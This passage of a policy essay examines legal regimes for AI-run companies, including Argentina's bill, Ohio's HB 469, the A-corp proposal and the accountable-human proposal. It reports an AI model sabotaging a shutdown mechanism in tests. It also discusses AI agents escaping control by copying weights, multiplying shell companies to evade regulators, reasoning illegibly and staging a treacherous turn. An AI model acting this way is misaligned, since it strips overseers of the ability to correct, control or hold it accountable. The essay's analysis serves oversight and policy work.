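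The comparison with death is speculative, because software need not care whether its company survives. Harari's point about sanctions does not depend on that comparison. Unlike a program, a human who manages a company that cannot pay a judgment may still fear prison or a ruined career. This is a strong objection to Milei's article and to the automated company in the original bill, but a weaker one to the DAO chapter, which keeps human administrators whom victims can sue and prosecutors can charge.

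Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agreed with Harari and wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. Under the bill, the company would have legal standing, as companies always have, but its AI agents would not.

Milei replied that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because regulators would have a named structure to deal with. Sturzenegger had told the Senate that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The best case for the experiment starts from the fact that people already let agents run businesses. A freelancer who dealt with an Argentine DAO would know who its administrators were and that its members had been identified, whereas Manfred's creditors cannot easily find out as much about Aineko LLC. Suppliers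 who saw the word "Automated" would know to ask for payment in advance. Limited liability might attract investors to useful businesses that nobody would otherwise fund, and other countries could watch the results before copying the plan.

These are good arguments for registration and disclosure, but not for having nobody in charge of the company. A regulator can deal with a named company at least as easily when it also has a named director. A label also doesn't help a pedestrian run over by an automated company's delivery robot, because the pedestrian never chose to deal with the company.

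### The European Parliament's electronic persons

Milei's plan would give the AI itself no legal status. The European Parliament considered going further in February 2017, when it passed a non-binding resolution asking the European Commission to examine ways of dealing with damage caused by robots. The options included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Victims would then have had a claim against the robot itself.

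In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics published an open letter opposing legal personhood for robots. They thought the idea overestimated what the most advanced robots could do, and they could find no legal model that suited a robot. If a robot's legal status were modelled on a human's, it might claim human rights such as dignity or pay. If it were modelled on a company's, humans would still have to represent and direct the robot, which would defeat the purpose. Some signatories suspected that manufacturers wanted to escape responsibility. If a robot had no money, its victims would still have had to rely on insurance or a fund.

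The European Commission never proposed legal personality for AI systems. An expert group it appointed concluded in 2019 that this was unnecessary, and in October 2020 the European Parliament itself declared that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The EU turned to product liability instead.

### The state bans

At least four US states prohibit AI personhood, according to *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026). Idaho's House Bill 720 of 2022 provides that AI, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". Fox News describes the law as reserving legal rights and personhood for human beings, but it excludes only those four categories, so Idaho's companies are still legal persons. North Dakota's House Bill 1361 of 2023 excludes the same four categories from the state's general definition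 of a person. Utah's House Bill 249 of 2024 forbids government bodies to grant or recognize legal personhood for AI, animals, plants or bodies of water. Legislators seem to have been at least as concerned about lawsuits on behalf of rivers as about software.

Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further. The Ohio Legislature's text declares AI systems "nonsentient entities" that cannot be legal persons or marry. Section 1357.04 would bar them from being appointed or serving as "any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a company or other legal entity, and would void any such appointment. The ban on AI directors would change nothing for corporations in states like Delaware, where directors must already be human, but it would matter more for LLCs. A Missouri House bill, the *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, contains a similar ban.

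Thad Claggett, the Ohio bill's sponsor, introduced it in September 2025 and told News From The States that courts must be able to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025) lists committee hearings that October and November, where an AI company was among the supporters. FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* (2025) records no vote in either chamber. The bill will lapse unless the legislature passes it before the two-year session ends on December 31, 2026.

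### Whether a ban stops an AI-run company

Markovic notes that personhood bans offer little protection because an AI-run business, like the espresso shop, would be an ordinary company that uses software. Ohio's ban on AI managers would reach further, but how far depends on how the founder sets up the company.

| Arrangement | Ban on AI personhood | Ohio's proposed ban on AI managers |
|---|---|---|
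| The operating agreement appoints an AI agent as manager | Blocks it only if a manager must be a person | Voids the appointment |
| A human is manager and approves whatever the agent decides | No effect | Probably no effect |
| Another company is manager and leaves decisions to the agent | No effect | Unclear |
| The LLC has no members and its agreement gives effect to a program's signed instructions | No effect | Unclear |

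The unclear cases depend on how a court reads the words "serve as" and "similar role". A court could decide that software which makes every decision serves as a manager, whatever its title, or that the software is only a tool of the company that holds the post. The second reading is closer to how American courts have treated software so far, and it would leave most AI-run companies unaffected.

Aineko LLC would be a natural first case for House Bill 469, because ClawBank says its agent Manfred registered the company in Ohio. The bill would void Manfred's appointment if Aineko's documents name it as manager, but Manfred could probably carry on as before if they name a human who never interferes. The founders could also register in another state. The bill covers "any" legal entity, but the internal affairs doctrine would probably keep it from applying to the managers of companies formed elsewhere.

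Voiding an appointment could even hurt the people Claggett wants to protect. Suppose an Ohio LLC appoints an AI agent as manager and the agent orders $50,000 of coffee machines. The price of the machines then falls, and the LLC refuses to pay, arguing that its manager never had any authority. The supplier should win, because the LLC chose the software and let it place orders, and the law already attributes a program's contracts to the company that uses it. But the supplier might have to go to court first. The legislature could spare it that by adding that a void appointment does not release the company from its contracts.

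## Two opposed reforms: the algorithmic corporation and the accountable human

Ohio's bill would restrict whom a company can appoint, but it would not help the victims of an AI-run business that cannot pay them. Two proposals address that problem and reach opposite conclusions. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes that the law create companies for AIs to run, because a court can take a company's property. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) points out that a court cannot send software to prison, and calls for a human in control of AI systems for that reason.

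### Which AI did it?

Arbel and colleagues open with an imaginary case set in 2030. A household lets its AI assistant speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small open-source agents to inspect nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been connecting through other people's networks, including a defense contractor's. Some agent had found weakly protected routers and entered their default passwords. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

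The paper distinguishes two kinds of identity that are missing here. Thin identity connects an AI's action to the human it was acting for, so that a court can ask whether that person did anything wrong. Thick identity sorts AIs into lasting actors with coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the actor that chose the harmful act.

Thin identity is not enough, because people cannot prevent everything their agents might do. Arbel and colleagues compare the problem to a murder by a Wal-Mart employee. Wal-Mart can screen and supervise its staff, but it cannot foresee every crime, whereas the employee can prevent the murder by not committing it. This is why the employee faces legal penalties as well as the employer. Like Wal-Mart, someone who uses an AI agent cannot prevent every harm, because checking every decision would cost more than the agent saves.

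A penalty works only if it falls on the right actor. In one thought experiment, Anna and Betty are twins whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna takes the blame for whatever Betty does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins are content as long as either of them succeeds, the law has to punish both, because otherwise Anna will confess to everything while Betty keeps the money.

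Copies of an AI model could resemble either pair. In tests by Palisade Research that the paper cites, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the prompt referred to shutting down the machine instead of the model. Models that already resisted did so more when the prompt warned that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models care about their copies. The wording could have affected the models for other reasons, so the tests do not settle whether seventeen copies are one actor or seventeen. Arbel and colleagues propose a way to govern AIs without answering that question.

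### Keys, tokens and a registry

An algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, would be a legal person that humans own and AIs run. Its owners would have to be identifiable, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was on the public record.

The owner gives an AI manager a master key, a secret code that produces digital signatures. An act binds the A-corp only if it carries a valid signature. The manager can give other AIs limited powers by issuing tokens, which might expire after an hour or allow purchases only up to $100. A national registry lists each A-corp's owners and public keys. Outsiders use these keys to check the A-corp's signatures, much as a browser checks that a website is genuine.

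Suppose the espresso shop were an A-corp, and its manager gave one agent a token to buy up to $10,000 of stock. If the agent tried to order $100,000 of machines, the supplier's software would check the order against the registry and reject it within a second, as a card terminal rejects a payment over the cardholder's limit. If the agent instead ordered $8,000 of the wrong machines, the A-corp would have to pay. It could not argue that the agent had exceeded its authority, because the law would not recognize the agent as a separate actor.

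The registry would improve on ordinary agency law for people who deal with such a company, because a supplier could look up an agent's limits. When Thomas Edison's agent hired singers in breach of secret instructions, the singers had to go to court over what they could reasonably have believed about the agent's authority.

Arbel and colleagues expect many businesses, but not enough, to want this assurance. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to check its credentials first, a money launderer prefers anonymity, and some sellers would rather not know. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AI agents to act through registered A-corps when doing anything economically significant in public. Businesses would have to check the agents' credentials, and those that didn't might share liability for any harm the agents caused. A milder version would cover only areas such as finance,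 health care and driving.

The signatures are good evidence of contracts and payments but much weaker evidence of a break-in. An agent can log in to a router with a default password without presenting a certificate. In the FBI case, an A-corp's records would show which agent bought a network service, but perhaps not which one entered the defense contractor's network. Investigators might still trace the intruder through the computing power it used, if an A-corp paid for it.

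### Whether an AI manager would protect the company's money

The A-corp is supposed to provide thick identity through self-interest. An AI pursuing almost any goal needs resources, above all computing power, without which it cannot run. The A-corp holds those resources. If it injures someone, a court can take some of its property, making it harder for the AI manager to pursue its goal. A competent manager will therefore take precautions even if it has no respect for the law. The argument requires only that the AI behave in a goal-directed way, not that it feel fear or be conscious.

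The manager also has a reason to be careful with its keys. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of Claude, one instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy controls the A-corp, it might let the other copy research taxis to the airport but would not give it the whole travel budget. A manager that trusts the wrong AI will lose the money, and its A-corp will fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single actors with stable goals. Courts could then penalize an A-corp without knowing how many AIs it contained.

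The argument depends on the AI needing the A-corp's own assets, which is not always the case. Andon Labs could keep paying for the model behind Luna, the agent that runs its San Francisco shop, even if the shop's account were empty. An AI might also copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a server outside the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues compare such a copy to DNA in a test tube, harmless until someone runs it. They expect sellers of computing power to prefer registered customers, whose contracts a court will enforce. Large data centers probably would, but a seller already paid in cryptocurrency has little need of a court. LoPucki's warning that companies without humans would do best in crime applies to these sellers too.

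Losses also have to change what the AI does. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties, and they invite skeptics to try it. A model that reacts to a penalty described in a prompt may still overlook one during months of running a business, as Luna overlooked the attendance policy it had written. Better memory could solve that problem, but it would not give the AI a stake in the company. The assets ultimately belong to the human owner, who can take them out as dividends or close the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner would not naturally let an AI spend company money on aims the owner does not share. They suggest that owners might give successful AIs a kind of salary by letting them use some of the assets for the AIs' own goals.

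An AI without such a salary has reason to avoid a fine only if the fine would interfere with its task. An agent whose goal is to sell $1 million of coffee machines by December 31 has no reason to avoid a judgment that will arrive the following April.

The prediction that badly governed A-corps will fail is more plausible, but it doesn't fully support the paper's argument, because competition might make A-corps coherent without making them law-abiding. Competition removes inefficient companies, including those whose agents work against each other, but a disciplined A-corp can still profit from dumping waste unless the penalties exceed the savings. An owner can also keep funding a company that loses money, as Andon Labs seems to be doing with its shop.

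### Sudden betrayal and gradual disempowerment

AI safety researchers worry about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue harmful goals openly. An A-corp could help such an AI gain power by letting it accumulate money. Arbel and colleagues reply that a dangerous AI would seek resources anyway, and that an A-corp would do so within a legal system that can monitor it, confiscate its assets and dissolve it. A lawful route to wealth would also make rebellion less attractive. Other A-corps that profit from trade would have a reason to help stop a rogue AI, and the tools they develop to monitor their own subagents could help humans monitor A-corps.

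These replies are reasonable for an AI that expects to lose more than it gains by breaking the law, but not for one that expects to end up beyond the reach of any court, because the threat of confiscation would not deter it. The paper says that A-corps cannot solve the whole alignment problem, which is how to reliably give AIs the goals that people intend.

If A-corps succeed, they might slowly come to control much of the economy and leave people with little influence. This gradual disempowerment would not require a betrayal. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits of automation will go somewhere, and without A-corps they might go to a few AI developers. Governments could tax A-corps and distribute the money, perhaps to workers who had lost their jobs. Voters could also keep AI out of critical sectors or let an A-corp grow only if it had a good record.

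This reply assumes that people would keep control of politics. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, points out that companies can spend money to influence elections, so an AI that ran a company could too. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* describes corporate personhood as "thin", covering property, contracts and lawsuits but not voting or free speech. That understates the rights of American companies, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution protects their independent spending on elections. Arbel and colleagues leave an A-corp's exact powers to lawmakers. A ban on political spending by A-corps would strengthen their reply, although it would probably face a constitutional challenge.

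### Companies that copy themselves

Hoel, of Bicameral Labs, and Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, call a company that AI runs with no accountable human a machine corporation, or M-corp. They spend much of their paper arguing that today's AIs lack the kind of consciousness that would justify human rights. They also oppose giving AI the more limited status of a company, because they expect any rights it receives to lead to demands for more.

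Hoel writes that an AI running a company "inherits all those rights too". This is legally wrong because the rights belong to the company, and even Delaware's draft lets the company's member replace the AI agent. But it fairly describes what the AI could do in practice if nobody intervened.

The more concrete danger is that M-corps could multiply. Markovic recounts a scenario in which thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already permits companies managed by smart contracts, and do business in the US or the EU. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group files court challenges, moves any assets the regulator could reach to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that an AI system cannot be jailed. An M-corp therefore breaks a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine, while a competitor with human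 managers also has to consider that someone might go to prison.

Prosecutors would also find it hard to prove what an M-corp intended. The evidence would be in records of the AI's reasoning, which could run to millions or billions of documents. Some developers are training models to reason in forms that people find harder to read, which researchers call neuralese.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) treats AI-run corporations as less of a concern because a state can dissolve any corporation it creates, which in effect gives these companies an off-switch already. This is a good answer for a single company in a cooperative state, but a poor one for the Marshall Islands scenario, because an American state cannot dissolve a foreign company, and dissolving one M-corp does not stop the program that runs its sister companies.

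Arbel and colleagues doubt that A-corps would multiply like this, because each would need registration and capital. They note that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But registering an LLC costs at most a few hundred dollars in most states, and people have long divided businesses to limit their losses. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which they cite, a New York taxi owner had allegedly split his fleet among ten corporations with two cabs each. Each cab carried only the legally required $10,000 of insurance. After one of the cabs severely injured a pedestrian, the state's highest court held that the complaint as written did not justify holding the owner personally liable. Software could divide a business among ten thousand companies and rearrange them every day.

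### When a fine deters

A simple calculation shows why moving assets matters so much. Let *g* be the gain from breaking a rule, *p* the chance that the regulator catches the company, *F* the fine and *A* the assets the regulator can reach when it collects. The company cannot lose more than it has, so a fine deters it only if

*p* × min(*F*, *A*) > *g*

where min(*F*, *A*) is the smaller of the fine and the assets. The formula assumes that whoever runs the company cares only about its money and understands the odds.

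Suppose an AI-run company can save $100,000 by skipping a safety check. The regulator has a 25 percent chance of catching it, and the fine is $1 million unless the table gives another figure.

| Company's situation | Most it can lose | Expected loss | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million in assets | $1 million | $250,000 | Yes |
| $300,000 in assets | $300,000 | $75,000 | No |
| $300,000 in assets and a $10 million fine | $300,000 | $75,000 | No |
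| $2 million in assets, of which it moves $1.9 million to a sister company | $100,000 | $25,000 | No |

Raising a fine above the company's assets adds no deterrence. If a company gains $100,000 by breaking a rule and has a 25 percent chance of being caught, both the fine and the company's assets must exceed $400,000, which is the gain divided by the chance of detection. If copying also hides which company broke the rule, and the chance of detection falls to 5 percent, both must exceed $2 million.

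**Minimum capital** raises *A*. A company that always kept $500,000 would expect to lose $125,000 by skipping the check, so it would perform it. A minimum of $250,000 would be too low, because the expected loss would be only $62,500. No single figure suits every business. If breaking a rule saved a company $300,000, the minimum would have to exceed $1.2 million. The money must also still be there when the regulator collects, and the limit on payments to the owner in Delaware's draft would help ensure that.

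**Compulsory insurance** mainly helps victims, because insurers often exclude fines and deliberate wrongs. Suppose skipping the check creates a 25 percent chance of an accident for which the company owes $1 million in damages. If the company has only $300,000 and no insurance, its expected loss is $75,000, and an injured person recovers less than a third of the damages. A policy that covers $1 million would pay the damages, less any deductible.

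Insurance can make the company more careful if the insurer can tell whether the company runs the check. An insurer that knows the company skips it will add about $250,000 to the premium, more than the $100,000 the company saves. An insurer that cannot tell will charge careful and careless companies the same. If the deductible is $20,000, the careless company then expects to lose only $5,000 by skipping the check, so insurance has weakened its reason to take care. The required cover also has to be large enough. The taxi corporations in *Walkovszky* carried all the insurance that New York demanded, but it was too little to cover the claim.

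**Personal liability** adds someone else's assets to the company's. If the company has $300,000 and its owner has $700,000, they can pay the whole $1 million fine between them, and the expected loss rises to $250,000. If the owner is an LLC with $1,000, the expected loss barely changes. Arbel and colleagues would start with limited liability for A-corp owners, partly to encourage people to use the form. They would still have courts hold owners personally liable for their own wrongs, fraud or inadequate funding. They are also open to unlimited liability if it proves necessary.

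The threat of prison can deter even a person who has no money, but it affects the company's decision only if the person at risk can stop the company from breaking the rule.

### A human with real control

As Markovic reports, Hoel and Aguirre would let a company register or do business in a jurisdiction only if a known person genuinely controlled it and answered for its conduct. They also propose a national registry that would give each AI agent an ID, like a license plate, tying it to a human supervisor. They would ban AI reasoning that people cannot read and make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability for harm. They add that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, could update those standards to cut M-corps off from banks.

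Most of these measures would strengthen deterrence. A registry makes it easier to find the company behind an agent, and readable reasoning makes it easier to prove what the agent did and why, so both raise the chance of a penalty. Banking rules make it harder to move assets out of reach. Readable records would also help insurers set premiums. But a model's readable explanation may not be the real reason for its decision, and people would need other software to help them read a billion documents.

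Hoel and Aguirre admit that they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as the accountable human. The same calculation suggests what such a person might charge. Suppose that, if the regulator catches the company and fines it $300,000, the accountable human has a 20 percent chance of spending a year in prison. With a 25 percent chance of detection, the overall risk of prison is 5 percent. Someone who values a year of freedom at $1 million would want $50,000 to accept that risk. Added to the $75,000 the company expects to lose in fines, that is more than the $100,000 it saves. Someone who values the year at $200,000 would accept $10,000, and the company would come out $15,000 ahead. The job would therefore tend to go to people who are desperate or who do not understand the danger.

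Requiring real control is meant to exclude such people, as the IRS excludes nominees from applying for a company's tax number. It is hard to prove who has control, though an official could check whether the human can stop the agent and move the company's money, and whether they have ever overruled it. But someone who has every formal power may still do whatever the software recommends. A limit on how many companies one person can answer for would at least make it expensive to run ten thousand companies.

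Even a sincere supervisor cannot review every decision if an agent makes 10,000 a day. Arbel and colleagues argue that punishing someone for harm they could not practicably have prevented is unfair and deters nothing. This is their main disagreement with Hoel and Aguirre. Both sides are partly right, because the supervisor cannot check each decision but can limit what the agent may spend, require approval for dangerous acts or decide not to run the business at all. For work that limits and approvals cannot make acceptably safe, Hoel and Aguirre's rule would mean doing without an AI-run company. That seems a small loss if the company runs a coffee shop, but it could be a large one if the company develops drugs.

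### What each reform asks of owners

| | A-corp | Accountable human |
|---|---|---|
| Human who must be identifiable | The owner | Someone with real control of the company |
| Routine supervision | Not required | Enough to keep real control |
| Personal risk | Normally only the investment, but more for the owner's own wrongs, fraud or underfunding | Responsibility for what the company does |
| What the registry links | Each A-corp to its owners and keys | Each AI agent to a human supervisor |
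| Evidence of decisions | Signatures showing which key authorized an act | Reasoning that people can read |

Under the A-corp proposal, the owner of the espresso shop could still put in $10,000 and turn to other things. The buyers would find the owner's name in the registry but would still have to show that the owner had done wrong or underfunded the shop. Under Hoel and Aguirre's proposal, the owner would have to keep real control of the shop or find someone who would. The buyers would then have a responsible person to pursue, though that person might not have the missing $370,000 either.

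Although opposed, both reforms would prohibit a company with no identifiable human behind it, such as Bayern's memberless LLC. Both would also link AI agents to people through a registry and make it hard for unregistered agents to use ordinary finance. A legislature could combine the reforms by requiring an A-corp to have a human who can stop its agents. It could also require minimum capital or insurance so that victims' compensation does not depend on that person's savings.

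Neither proposal can work in one country alone if M-corps can register elsewhere. Hoel and Aguirre have not worked out how far a jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another. Arbel and colleagues hope for international agreements like those on bank capital, and in the meantime would use access to large markets to pressure other countries. American courts would normally let the Marshall Islands decide who may manage a Marshall Islands company. But the US could enforce a rule that American banks and sellers must check an AI agent's credentials without the Marshall Islands' consent, because the rule would regulate the banks and sellers.
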